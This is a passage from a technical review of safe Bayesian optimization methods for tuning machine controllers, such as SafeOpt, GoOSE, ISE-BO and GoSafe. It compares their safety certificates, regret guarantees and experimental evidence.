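| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The 2,862 unsafe runs mentioned earlier therefore came from the worst of the 100 functions, and the average rate was much lower. The table also shows that with the correct B, which makes the guarantee valid, nearly a third of the runs never started, presumably because the safe set could not grow beyond its seed. When B was doubled for extra caution, more than two thirds of the runs never started.

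LoSBO avoids this price by certifying inputs without the GP. Suppose measurement noise never exceeds E and a test at x gives the result y. The true value at x is then at least y − E, so every x′ with

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

is safe, where h is the threshold and L is the Lipschitz constant. If L and E are right, this holds with certainty. The GP only helps to choose among inputs that are already safe, so the user can adjust β freely, even during a run. However, the exploration guarantee of SafeOpt no longer applies. Fiedler and co-authors suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, although they did not observe any.

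LoSBO had a generous start in these experiments. The authors obtained L by measuring the steepest slope of the true function and adding 10%, which nobody can do on a real machine. But the method does tolerate a bad GP. When they made the lengthscale four times too long, SafeOpt with its rigorous formula violated the safety limit in 12.57% of runs, while LoSBO's certificate was unaffected. (They also report 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 for the worst function. That is below the average, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

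### Restricted UCB with a Lipschitz certificate

LoS-GP-UCB, the third method in the paper, is SAFE-UCB with LoSBO's certificate. It drops the expanders and potential maximisers that LoSBO keeps, so it needs no grid. Its safe set consists of the seed and a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around each tested input. With h = 0, E = 0.02 and L = 2, a result of y = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.24. The algorithm maximises UCB within each ball by gradient ascent from several starting points and takes the best point found. After 50 tests there are about 50 balls, however many parameters the machine has, and the algorithm can search them in parallel.

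LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than rigorous SafeOpt in a test on 100 functions of one input from a Matérn kernel, with 1,000 runs for each function.

The comparison with LoSBO is better evidence about the restricted rule, because both methods certify inputs in the same way and use β = 2. Leaving out the expanders did not reduce the number of tests and slightly worsened performance. The restricted method's advantage over rigorous SafeOpt probably comes from the certificate, since LoSBO, which keeps the expanders, also beat SafeOpt.

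The loss was small even though performance was also the safety measure, which should make trapping in local optima more likely. Fiedler and co-authors suggest that β = 2 makes the search optimistic enough to avoid serious underexploration. Their choice of seeds probably helped too. They drew each seed from the interval around the highest peak where the function stays above the safety threshold by at least E, so a safe path always led from the seed to the global optimum, although the function could dip along the way.

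LoS-GP-UCB should be most useful with more parameters, but there is less evidence for that case. The experiments compared it only with random search, on the two-input Camelback function, the six-input Hartmann function and a ten-input Gaussian bump, with 100 runs of 100 tests on each. They show that a restricted search is practical in ten dimensions, but not that it is faster there than SafeOpt on a sequence of lines. The ten-dimensional function, exp(−4‖x‖²), also has only one peak, so a search cannot get stuck in a local optimum. The runs on it started at a height of 0.4, about 0.48 away from the peak.

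### What a monotone safety function guarantees

Losalka and Scarlett prove that their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, does not need expanders in one class of problems. In this class, a single function f must stay at or below h, and a variable s, such as a drug dose, sets the level of caution. The theorems require that f never falls as s rises, that s = 0 is safe for every value of the other variables, that at least one input is unsafe, and that the user knows a valid upper bound B on the complexity of f.

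The search can then reach every safe input by raising s step by step from s = 0. All the settings on the way are safe because f is no higher there than at the safe input where the search ends.

The bound on regret follows from the way M-SafeUCB chooses its tests. It normally tests points whose upper confidence bound is equal to h. If the bounds are valid, the gap between h and the true value is at most the width of the confidence interval:

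h − f(x) ≤ 2βσ(x)

A test can therefore have high regret only where the model is uncertain, and testing there reduces the uncertainty. Summing over T tests gives a cumulative regret of order β√(Tγ), where γ is the most information that T tests can provide. With a squared-exponential kernel, the average regret per test goes to zero. M-SafeUCB also tests the most uncertain of its candidates each time, so it locates the entire boundary of the safe region with an error of order β√(γ/T). Neither bound includes the number of grid points, whereas SafeOpt's bound grows with the number of reachable inputs.

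In the experiments, M-SafeUCB tended to have the lowest regret, but SafeOpt was often close when it had a correct Lipschitz constant. On the pendulum task, the two had very similar regret, but SafeOpt took much more computing time to find its expanders. This supports the claim about computing time even for problems with only two inputs.

Low cumulative regret is harder to achieve when performance and safety are separate functions, because the search may have to run many tests that perform poorly to widen the safe set. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) proves a regret bound for this case. Its method, M-SafeOpt, requires only the safety function g to rise with the variable s, and a point is safe when g(s, x) ≤ h. The method discards values of the other variables x that can no longer contain the optimum, and it raises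 s at the edge of the safe set only where doing so could improve performance.

To judge this, the user must supply two more constants, L_f, the fastest that performance can rise with s, and L_g, the slowest that g can rise with s. Suppose the certified range for some x ends at s = 0.4, where the lower bound on g is 0.2 below the limit. If L_g is 0.5, g must reach its limit by s = 0.8. If the upper bound on performance at s = 0.4 is 0.6 and L_f is 1, performance between s = 0.4 and s = 0.8 cannot exceed 1.0. If the search has already found a setting that is sure to reach 1.1, it does not need to widen the range for this x.

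The theorem puts cumulative regret at no more than the order of

(1 + L_f/L_g) · (β_g √(Tγ_g) + β_f √(Tγ_f))

where the subscripts refer to the models of g and f. The ratio L_f/L_g converts uncertainty about safety into lost performance. If g hardly changes with s, a small uncertainty about g leaves a wide range of s uncertified, and performance may rise a lot within that range.

Losalka and Scarlett tested M-SafeOpt on a simulated trial of two drugs, in which efficacy peaked at intermediate doses, and on a function with three local optima. M-SafeOpt's average regret fell steadily. SafeOpt-MC and the variance rule kept testing poor settings, and their cumulative regret did not level off. These two methods had still found the good settings, because they also performed well when measured by the quality of their current best guess for every x.

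These results do not vindicate plain SAFE-UCB, because neither method chooses its tests by UCB alone.

### What restricted UCB needs without monotonicity

SGP-UCB, the method in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, requires no monotone variable, but its first phase, which tests inputs at random, needs a rich initial set of inputs known to be safe. The target, x*, is the best input in the whole domain with a safety margin of at least ε. The second phase, SAFE-UCB, can find x* only if the safe set contains it.

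Amani and co-authors derive how long the first phase must last. With valid confidence bounds, the lower bound on g at x* is at least ε − 2βσ_g(x*), so x* is certified once σ_g(x*) is at most ε/(2β). If the safety function depends on a finite number of coefficients, the variance at x* after T′ random tests is at most 2λ/(2λ + mT′), where λ is the noise variance and m measures how well the seed covers the least explored combination of coefficients. This is small enough when

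T′ ≥ 8λβ² / (mε²)

A second condition sets a minimum length that depends on m and δ. The total regret is then at most ΔT′ + β√(CTγ), where Δ is the largest difference in performance between any two inputs and C depends on the noise. The first term bounds the regret from widening, and the second is the usual bound for unconstrained UCB.

With a linear safety function, the seed needs only about as many inputs as there are parameters, provided the inputs point in independent directions. With the squared-exponential kernel, it needs many more, on the order of (d + ln(T/ε))^d for d parameters. Ignoring constants, with T = 500 and ε = 0.01 this gives about 160 inputs for two parameters and 23 million for six.

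The first phase would also have to be impractically long. For the squared-exponential kernel, the 8 in the formula becomes 16. With the settings used in the paper's experiments, T′ would exceed 70,000 even if m were 1. In those experiments, the first phase instead ended once the safe region had not grown for 20 tests, or after 100 tests at the latest.

Those experiments include one of the few direct comparisons of restricted UCB with expander methods when performance and safety are separate. Each method ran for 500 tests in 30 random problems, with 100 possible inputs drawn from a disc. One of the methods was SAFE-UCB, which is SGP-UCB without its first phase.

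With a large seed, SGP-UCB beat SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt. With a medium seed, StageOpt did better on average, and with a small seed, SGP-UCB performed poorly. SAFE-UCB did badly with all three seed sizes. Its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of tests because it never expanded the safe set properly.

SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt used a Lipschitz certificate in this experiment, while SAFE-UCB used the lower confidence bound, so part of their advantage may come from certification. The comparison between SAFE-UCB and full SGP-UCB doesn't have this problem, because both used the same certificate and score and differed only in the random tests at the start. With a large enough seed, the later gains from up to 100 tests chosen without regard for performance outweighed the initial losses over a run of 500.

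### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still refines the expander methods. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) reduces computation in other ways and keeps both potential maximisers and expanders. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* also chooses the most uncertain input from these two sets.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety functions and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. The method performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC in simulation and safely improved the initial controller on a real test vehicle. These results support the Lipschitz certificate, but they don't show the effect of leaving out expanders, because both methods use them. LoS-GP-UCB with the same certificate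 would have been an informative third method to compare.

The existing results are hard to combine into an estimate of speed because each paper uses its own test functions, certificates and seeds. Stenger and colleagues identify the lack of standard benchmarks as a general problem in controller tuning and have begun a shared collection of tuning tasks called TuneControl.

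## Can a method widen the safe region only when it pays?

A search can widen the safe region only where a better setting might lie. GoOSE does this and keeps almost the same guarantee as SafeOpt, but it doesn't check whether the possible gain is worth the tests. ISE-BO compares what a test would reveal about safety with what it would reveal about the optimum, and it did about as well as SafeOpt in most of its experiments. PIBU and A-SafeBO can leave a local optimum more easily because they accept some unsafe tests.

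### GoOSE

SafeOpt and StageOpt use tests to learn the whole reachable region, including parts that are unlikely to contain the optimum. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause consider this wasteful in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). Their method, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), is an add-on to an ordinary optimizer such as UCB. The optimizer proposes an input, and GoOSE runs extra tests only if it can't yet certify that input as safe.

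GoOSE works with two sets. The pessimistic safe set is the usual safe set. The optimistic safe set contains the inputs that further tests might still certify. One step of optimistic reasoning from a set S gives

O(S) = every x for which some z in S has up(z) − L · d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0

where up(z) is the upper bound on the safety margin at z and ε is the accuracy beyond which GoOSE stops measuring. GoOSE repeats this step until it adds nothing new. The optimizer may propose any input in the optimistic set, so it can look beyond the certified region, which an indicator-restricted search cannot do.

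A round goes as follows:

1. The optimizer proposes an input x*. If x* is in the safe set, the engineer tests it and the round ends.
2. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the inputs whose safety is still uncertain by how useful they are for reaching x*, for instance by the length of the path from each one to x*.
3. It takes the highest-ranked inputs that a single good result could certify, and finds the safe inputs where such a result could occur.
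4. Among these, it tests the one with the widest interval for safety and updates the model.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until x* either enters the safe set or drops out of the optimistic set. If x* drops out, the optimizer has to propose something else.

Suppose a machine has five possible gains, its safety margin changes by at most 0.4 per unit of gain, and ε is 0.1.

| Gain | Upper bound on performance | Bounds on safety margin | In the safe set |
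|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | not yet useful | no |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.70 | yes |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.60 | yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.15 to 0.65 | yes |
| 5 | 1.2 | not yet useful | no |

SAFE-UCB would test gain 3, the most promising safe gain. SafeOpt would test gain 2 if no other interval, for performance or safety, is wider than 0.60. That test might certify gain 1, which cannot be the best. With GoOSE, UCB proposes gain 5. Only gain 4 could certify it (0.65 − 0.4 is above 0), so GoOSE tests gain 4.

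If the test narrows the range for the margin at gain 4 to 0.42–0.60, gain 5 enters the safe set. If it narrows the range to 0.20–0.45, gain 5 leaves the optimistic set, because 0.45 − 0.4 − 0.1 is negative, and the optimizer then turns to gain 3. GoOSE doesn't test gain 2 to learn about gain 1 in either case.

GoOSE would also escape the trap in the earlier example with inputs A, B and C. UCB would propose C, because its upper bound of 2.0 is above A's 1.1. With an ε of 0.1, GoOSE would test B four times, as SafeOpt does, and then certify C. If the upper bound at C had been below 1.0, GoOSE would not have tested B, but SafeOpt still would have.

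### What GoOSE guarantees and what it ignores

The theorem's assumptions are close to those for SafeOpt. With β at its theoretical value, every test is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound on the number of safety tests is also almost the same, with N in place of N + 1. GoOSE needs that many only if the optimizer keeps querying new parts of the region, so the number of tests it avoids depends on the problem, and its worst case is no better than SafeOpt's.

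Turchetta and colleagues show in a corollary that if an optimizer's proposals depend only on the data, the proposals GoOSE lets it test are the same as if it had known the final safe region from the start. An optimizer with a regret guarantee therefore keeps that guarantee within the region, not counting the tests used to establish safety.

However, GoOSE does not weigh the performance lost by widening against the likely benefit. In the example with A, B and C, the model's prediction for C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. C has only a 16% chance of beating A's performance of 1.0, and the expected improvement is 0.083. Compared with testing A, each of the four tests of B loses 0.8 and the first test of C loses 1.0 on average, for a total of 4.2. The detour is expected to reduce cumulative regret only if about 50 or more tests follow it. GoOSE with UCB would make the detour even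 if the engineer had only five tests left.

An optimistic optimizer can also prompt many attempts to widen the safe region. With a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and β = 3, an input far from all the data has an upper bound of 3. UCB will keep proposing such inputs until the search finds a setting with a value of about 3, as long as the inputs stay in the optimistic set.

### Tests of GoOSE

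Turchetta and colleagues combined GoOSE with UCB and compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions from a GP, 40 one-dimensional and 10 two-dimensional. Each function determined both performance and safety. They set β to 3 and used confidence bounds instead of a Lipschitz constant to certify inputs as safe and find expanders. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than that of the other two methods. Its advantage was larger in two dimensions, where more points on the edge of the safe region are irrelevant to the optimum.

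Average regret here is cumulative regret divided by the number of tests, so the result shows that GoOSE made fewer poor tests but is weaker evidence of how soon it found the best setting. The plots cover only about 30 tests on problems with one input and 50 on problems with two. The comparison also leaves out SAFE-UCB, so it can't show whether GoOSE keeps the speed of restricted search.

A second set of experiments gives better evidence that choosing a direction saves tests. A simulated rover had to reach a target on maps of Mars without crossing slopes that were too steep. Over 64 scenarios, GoOSE needed 30% as many samples to find its first path as an earlier method by the same group, which explores without a target. GoOSE becomes equivalent to that method if every uncertain input has the same priority, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of setting priorities. SEO, a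 method that can be given a target but doesn't guarantee finding a path, needed 38% as many samples as the earlier method. SEO's travel cost was much lower, at 0.7% of the earlier method's, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE.

The results are less favourable for controllers. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) lists four obstacles to using the original GoOSE: the Lipschitz constant is unknown, the method needs a fine grid, finding the optimistic set takes a lot of computation, and the algorithm does not account for external changes that it cannot control. The paper adapts GoOSE to address these. Over ten runs under constant conditions, the adapted version reached the same solution as constrained Bayesian optimization but took longer.

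*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) used GoOSE as a benchmark on a motion stage, a platform that moves to precise positions. After a 10 mm step, the position error reached zero in about 120 milliseconds with controller gains from either GoOSE or a version of SafeOpt that needs no grid, and in 160 milliseconds with gains from automatic tuning. By this measure, directed widening produced a final controller no better than SafeOpt's.

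Chan and co-authors, who worked on plasma treatments in medicine, proposed a simpler method related to GoOSE. It finds the most promising input, inside or outside the safe set, and projects it onto the edge of the set. It then tests the most uncertain safe input near that point.

### ISE: testing for information about safety

SafeOpt and GoOSE both use the width of a confidence interval to choose between expanders. A wide interval shows that the model knows little about that input, but a test there may still reveal little about the inputs the search wants to certify. Bottero, Luis and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), measure the information about safety directly. Their method, ISE, chooses the safe input x that maximises

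ISE(x) = the largest value, over all inputs z, of H(z) − E[H(z) after a test at x]

H(z) is the entropy of the question whether z is safe. It equals 1 bit when the model gives z a 50% chance of being safe and approaches 0 as the model becomes certain either way. The exact expectation is intractable, so the paper uses a close approximation:

H(z) ≈ exp(−0.459 · (μ_g(z)/σ_g(z))²) bits

Suppose z has a 50% chance of being safe. If the safety margins at x and z have a correlation of 0.9, a noiseless test at x removes an average of about 0.55 bits of uncertainty about whether z is safe. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes about 0.13 bits. If z is already 98% likely to be safe, the uncertainty is 0.16 bits, and even a test with a correlation of 0.9 removes only 0.10. ISE therefore tends to choose safe inputs that are strongly correlated with undecided ones, and these usually lie near the edge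 of the safe set.

The rule needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a grid, and it accounts for differences in measurement noise. But the program has to search over x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions. When there are many parameters, Bottero and colleagues restrict each step to a random line, as Kirschner and colleagues did for the laser.

The 2022 theorem shows that if the safe set stops growing, ISE eventually reduces the model's variance below any chosen level throughout the set. But the bound on the number of tests is useless for planning because it contains the factor exp(0.459 · M²/ε), where M limits the predicted mean and ε here is the target variance. With M = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a target standard deviation of 0.1, the bound exceeds 10²¹ tests even if the information term γ is only 1.

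Bottero and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result for a finite list of inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, ISE eventually certifies every reachable input. An input is reachable if every GP with valid bounds and small enough uncertainty would certify it. The bound on the number of tests grows with the number of truly safe inputs, including any that the search can't reach.

### ISE-BO: safety or the optimum

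ISE ignores performance. The 2024 paper therefore pairs it with max-value entropy search (MES), an acquisition function that measures how much a test would reveal about the value of the optimum. The combined method, ISE-BO, uses whichever score is higher:

next input = the x in S with the highest value of max{ISE(x), MES(x)}

For one plausible value f* of the optimum, MES is

MES(x) = zφ(z)/(2Φ(z)) − ln Φ(z), with z = (f* − μ_f(x))/σ_f(x)

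and the method averages this over several plausible values. Both scores measure information, so they have the same units. Still, the comparison works best when performance and safety vary on a similar scale.

Bottero and colleagues explain why each half would be inefficient on its own. ISE tests near the edge of the safe set until the set can grow no further. It then reduces the uncertainty at the edge to a very low level before turning to the inside, where the optimum may be. MES widens the safe set only while the optimum might plausibly lie near the edge. Once that becomes unlikely, it concentrates on the inside for many tests, even if the safe set doesn't yet contain the reachable optimum.

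MES would have this problem with the poor edge input B. For f* = 1.1, its score is 0.078 at A and 0.008 at B, so a restricted search with MES would test A.

For a simplified version of MES, the paper proves that ISE-BO eventually certifies the reachable optimum and determines its performance to any chosen accuracy. But the ISE score does not depend on how well an undecided input is likely to perform, so ISE-BO may still use tests to certify poor settings when it widens the safe region.

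ITL, the method in *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), can avoid this. It chooses the test that gives the most information about a set of target inputs, which may lie outside the region where it can test. ITL becomes a safe optimizer if tests must stay in the safe set and the targets are the inputs that could still be the best. It then tests only to learn about those inputs.

### What the ISE-BO experiments show

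The experiments include an indicator-restricted rule that maximises MES within the safe set. It certifies inputs in the same way as ISE-BO and the modified SafeOpt, so the comparison shows the effect of the selection rule.

| Problem | ISE-BO compared with SafeOpt | Restricted MES |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random problems with two inputs, one function for performance and safety | similar | similar to both |
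| 50 random problems with two inputs, separate functions | similar | very poor |
| One input, long stretch just above the safety threshold | faster than SafeOpt with a badly chosen Lipschitz constant | stays mostly near the local optimum |
| Four and six inputs, noise differs between regions | better | worst of the safe methods |
| Simulated rotating pendulum, two gains | similar | slower |

The first two rows are surprising, because a search should get stuck more easily when one function measures both performance and safety. Bottero and colleagues explain that in random problems, the edge of the current safe set is often also a promising place for the optimum, so looking for a better setting also widens the set. When the functions are independent, looking for better performance doesn't particularly lead the search to the edge. SAFE-UCB still got stuck in some of the 2015 runs with a shared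 function.

The third row uses a function designed to trap the search in a local optimum. From the seed, the search can go left to that optimum or right to a better one, through a stretch where the function is barely safe. ISE-BO explored the left side first, then explored to the right once that became more informative.

In the fourth row, two equally good optima lie in opposite halves of the space, and measurements are noisier in one half. SafeOpt-type methods tested both halves about equally often, while ISE-BO could take the noise into account. ISE-BO's clear advantages over SafeOpt thus come from problems that suit it. It had no clear advantage on the ordinary random functions or the pendulum.

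The three safe methods rarely tested an unsafe input on the random functions. The rates were 0.001 for ISE-BO and SafeOpt and 0.004 for restricted MES, compared with 0.379 for MES without a safety constraint. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but 0.379 makes sense only as a fraction, about 38% of tests.

### PIBU: improvement inside, uncertainty at the boundary

Englert and Toussaint, in *Combined Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation Skills* (2016), developed their rule for robots that learn only whether a trial succeeded. If a robot fails to open a door, there may be no measured margin to show how close it came. The method therefore fits a GP classifier, a model with a hidden function g that is positive where it predicts success and negative where it predicts failure. The acquisition function, PIBU, has two terms:

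a(x) = PI(x) · 1[g(x) ≥ 0] + σ_g²(x) · 1[g(x) = 0]

PI is the probability of improvement, the chance that a test beats the best successful result so far. The first term is an indicator-weighted acquisition function, and the second gives higher scores to uncertain points on the predicted boundary between success and failure. PIBU thus extends a restricted rule with an incentive to test at the edge, without computing which inputs are expanders.

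This boundary is much riskier than the edge of a usual safe set, because the model predicts about a 50% chance of failure there. In the experiments, the prior added some caution. The hidden function had a prior mean of −7, so the model predicted failure far from any successful trial, which kept the boundary close to the known successes.

The two terms also differ in scale. PI is at most 1, while the hidden function's prior variance was 100 in the experiments, so the second term can dominate until the search has learned a lot about the boundary.

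Englert and Toussaint use PIBU inside a larger method called CORL. CORL handles known costs, such as jerky movement, with ordinary motion optimization and uses PIBU for a few poorly understood parameters. They tested several combinations on an artificial problem with several local optima, starting from 100 random successful settings.

| Method | Runs that found the global optimum | Mean number of failures |
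|---|---|---|
| PIBU alone | 100 | 8.49 |
| UCB alone | 97 | 14.53 |
| CORL with PIBU | 100 | 2.04 |
| CORL with UCB | 92 | 4.38 |
| CORL with safe active learning | 99 | 1.74 |

Safe active learning had slightly fewer failures, but unlike PIBU, it could measure the distance to the boundary when it came close. CORL had only one parameter to explore in this problem, so learning the boundary was easy.

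In the real experiment, a PR2 robot learned to open a door with less force, starting from one demonstration. PIBU chose where the fingers held the handle and how far they opened. In one run, 14 of its 40 trials failed. Over four runs of 100 trials each, its failure rate averaged 15.7%, compared with 19.0% for CMA, an evolutionary algorithm. CMA's failure rate varied a lot between runs, so four runs are weak evidence of a difference. The best return was 0.45 for PIBU and 0.41 for CMA.

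Englert and Toussaint call PIBU secure, although it allows failed trials. This is acceptable when a failure only leaves a door closed, but PIBU does not protect a machine that one bad test could break.

### A-SafeBO: leaving a local optimum on a small budget

*Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for Fast Exploration Under Safety Constraints* (Han, Jeong and Kim, 2023) presents A-SafeBO, a method for factories, where tests are expensive and a low yield causes losses. A-SafeBO uses the first 90% of its tests to widen the safe region and the last 10% to find the best input inside it. It checks whether it is stuck by counting how many earlier tests lie close to the latest one.

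If the count is high and there have been few violations, A-SafeBO looks for a new safe seed, which may lie on the far side of an unsafe gap. The score for this search is

a(x) = σ(x) · s(μ(x) − βσ(x) − h), with s(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ)

where h is the safety threshold. An input qualifies if its upper bound is at least h, so the method may test any input that could be safe.

With h = 0 and β = 2, an untested input with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.12, while a peak whose value is already well known, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, scores 0.036. A-SafeBO therefore ranks the untested input higher, although it has a 50% chance of being unsafe. If too many tests violate the threshold, the method usually returns to a more cautious score. With a permitted violation rate of 5% and 100 tests, that takes about five violations.

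The method needs no tuned kernel because it shortens the lengthscale and raises the complexity limit B on a fixed schedule. By the end of a run, B is 32 times its initial value. Since β includes B, β is at least 5.7 halfway through the run. At that point, the untested input in the example scores only 0.003, while the known peak scores 0.034. In this example, the search would jump to unknown regions mainly early in the run.

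Han and colleagues compared A-SafeBO with SafeOpt and StageOpt on four test functions with 2 to 10 inputs and on a model of a power plant. They ran each method 100 times per problem with 1,000 tests, and did the same with 100 tests. A-SafeBO found better settings than the other two on every problem, and with 1,000 tests its share of safe tests was similar to or higher than theirs.

For the two-input functions, however, the threshold was chosen so that an unsafe gap separated the starting points from the global optimum. SafeOpt and StageOpt are designed not to cross such a gap, so the comparison mostly shows what a search can gain when it is allowed to take risks. It does not show that A-SafeBO explores a connected safe region more efficiently.

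HdSafeBO, from *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, also combines an optimistic view of safety with a way to leave a small region. It searches a box around the best safe point found so far. A round fails if any test is unsafe or if nothing improves. When the box reaches its minimum size, the method resets it to its initial size and keeps all the data. The larger box gives the search another chance to leave a local peak, but it doesn't direct the search towards inputs that could enlarge the safe set.

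### Methods from 2026

Among the newest work, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) is the closest to GoOSE. It keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic safe set for an agent that moves through an environment and whose actions have uncertain results. A new state enters either set only if the agent can reach it and return to the current safe set without breaking the safety condition on the way. Tuning a controller doesn't require planning for the return if the engineer can just restore the old gains.

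*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on how much widening is worthwhile. Its reinforcement learning method, SOOPER, gives the agent adjustable bonuses for expanding the safe region and for exploring. In the experiments, large bonuses caused too much exploration and small ones too little, and an intermediate value gave the lowest cumulative regret. The choice mattered less in longer runs, where regret from early exploration is less important. Someone tuning a machine with few trials would have to pick a good bonus before seeing many results.

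Two other papers from the same year improve the confidence bounds but still widen the safe region as SafeOpt does, by choosing tests from the potential maximisers and expanders. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts β after each test according to whether the test was unsafe and the violation rate the user accepts. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* derives new bounds.

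### What each method needs and spends

| Method | Needed beforehand, besides a safe start | When it spends tests on widening | Accepts risky tests on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | Lipschitz constant or reliable GP bounds, accuracy ε, a grid | when the optimizer proposes an uncertified input | no |
| ISE-BO | reliable GP bounds, similar scales for performance and safety | when a test reveals more about safety than about the optimum | no |
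| PIBU | a prior that predicts failure far from known successes | when uncertainty at the boundary outweighs the chance of improvement | yes |
| A-SafeBO | total budget, permitted violation rate, limits for detecting that it is stuck | during the first 90% of tests | yes |

None of these rules compares the expected gain from widening the safe region with the loss over the remaining tests. A-SafeBO uses the total budget to set the length of its two phases and the schedule for changing the lengthscale and B, but not to make this comparison. M-SafeOpt, from *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, comes closer in one respect, because its two extra constants let it rule out widening that could not improve on a setting already found.

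## Which traps remain for methods that widen the safe region?

Deliberately widening the safe region lets a search escape a local optimum only if safe steps lead to a better setting. SafeOpt can still miss the best setting if that setting lies beyond a stretch of unsafe inputs, or if the rule for certifying inputs is so cautious that the safe set stops growing early. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt cross unsafe gaps by interrupting tests that become dangerous, and other methods use data from similar machines. An overly cautious rule is harder to fix, because loosening it usually lets in more unsafe inputs.

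### Safe regions beyond a gap

In the first section's example, a search that starts at a gain of 2 cannot cross the dangerous resonance between 5 and 7 to reach the best gain, 8, because the step that the Lipschitz rule permits shrinks towards 0 as the safety margin does.

More tests do not enlarge the reachable set, because it depends on g, L, ε and the seed, and a test changes none of these. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) state in a proposition that SafeOpt can discover the optimum at a later iteration only if the optimum was already reachable from the seed. An indicator-restricted search with the same certificate has the same limit.

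A GP's lower confidence bound is not tied to the Lipschitz rule, so it might in principle certify an input on the far side of a gap. Li and colleagues prove that with the usual kernels it cannot do so far from the data. Suppose the safety model has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the noise has standard deviation s, and the N results have a mean square of at most 1. If an input's covariance with every tested input is at most c, and c is below s/√N, then

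Pr(g(x) ≥ 0) ≤ Φ( (Nc/s²) / √(1 − Nc²/s²) )

The numerator is the highest mean the model could predict there, and the denominator is the smallest standard deviation it could have. Far from the data, c is tiny, so the bound is close to 50%, which is too low for any cautious search. The result does not depend on the acquisition function, so it also applies to SafeOpt-type searches that certify inputs this way.

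In Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example, N is 10, s is 0.1 and the lengthscale is 0.126. At distances over 0.56 from the nearest test, c is below 0.002 and the bound is about Φ(2), so a search with β = 2 cannot certify any point as safe. The second safe region is more than 0.7 away, and they conclude that ordinary safe learning never explores it. The calculation does not quite support "never", because the radius grows with the number of tests. With the same lengthscale, it is 0.68 after 60 measurements and 0.72 after 100. These radii are worst-case limits, though, and the regions explored with GPs in practice are smaller.

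However, the search can jump any gap when the safety threshold lies at least β prior standard deviations below the prior mean, because the model then classifies every input as safe until data show otherwise. The machine's only protection in that case is the prior, which defeats the purpose of a safe search.

### GoSafe: trying a controller and stepping in

SafeOpt gets a safety result only after a test ends. On a robot, a test takes time, so a program can monitor it and intervene. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to try controllers outside the safe set. If the robot gets too close to a state from which no known controller could keep it safe, the program switches to a backup controller.

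For this the program has to know which controllers work from which states. GoSafe's safe set therefore contains pairs, each made up of a controller and a starting state. The search has three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state until there is nothing more to gain.
2. It starts the robot from other states that it has certified as safe, to learn where backups work.
3. It tries the most uncertain controllers outside the safe set and switches to a backup whenever the robot reaches the edge of the known safe states. A controller that completes its test without interruption joins the safe set, and the search returns to the first stage to explore around it.

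An interrupted controller may have been safe after all, so GoSafe reconsiders it once it knows backups for more states.

GoSafe makes similar assumptions to SafeOpt about the safety functions, the noise and the seed, and every test is again safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It also converges to within ε of the best controller in a reachable set that includes regions beyond a gap. This set contains the globally best controller if that controller never takes the robot to the edge of the states with a known backup. If it first swings the robot through unfamiliar states, GoSafe may interrupt it every time.

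Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep balanced upright. They tuned two gains without the rod ever falling, using 20 tests in the first stage and 100 in the second. In the third stage, GoSafe interrupted most tests but eventually found a second safe region, whose best controller was slightly better than SafeOpt's.

The GoSafe experiments also included the constraint-weighted EI of Gelbart and co-authors, which found a similar controller after 28 tests with 10 failures in one run and 18 tests with 7 failures in another. It used a lengthscale ten times as long to explore faster, so its speed doesn't come from the acquisition function alone. GoSafe avoided all failures but used more than 100 extra tests for a small improvement.

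### GoSafeOpt and the robot arm

GoSafe divides the robot's possible states into a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three state variables. Sukhija and colleagues instead store the states the robot passes through during ordinary safe tests. A controller that is safe from the usual start is also safe from every state along its path, because the future depends only on the current state. Each safe test therefore provides many states from which its controller can serve as a backup, without extra tests.

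During a risky test, the program compares the robot's current state x with the stored pairs of a controller a and a state z. The test continues as long as at least one pair satisfies, for every safety function,

low(a) ≥ L_x · (distance between x and z + Ξ)

Here low(a) is the lower bound on the controller's safety margin, L_x limits how fast the margin changes with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. If low(a) is 8 for a stored controller, L_x is 2 and Ξ is 1, the test can continue while the robot is within a distance of 3 from the stored state.

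Including Ξ makes the switch safe. If the condition fails at one measurement but held at the previous one, the state has moved by at most Ξ in between, so the backup from the previous measurement still has a margin of at least 0.

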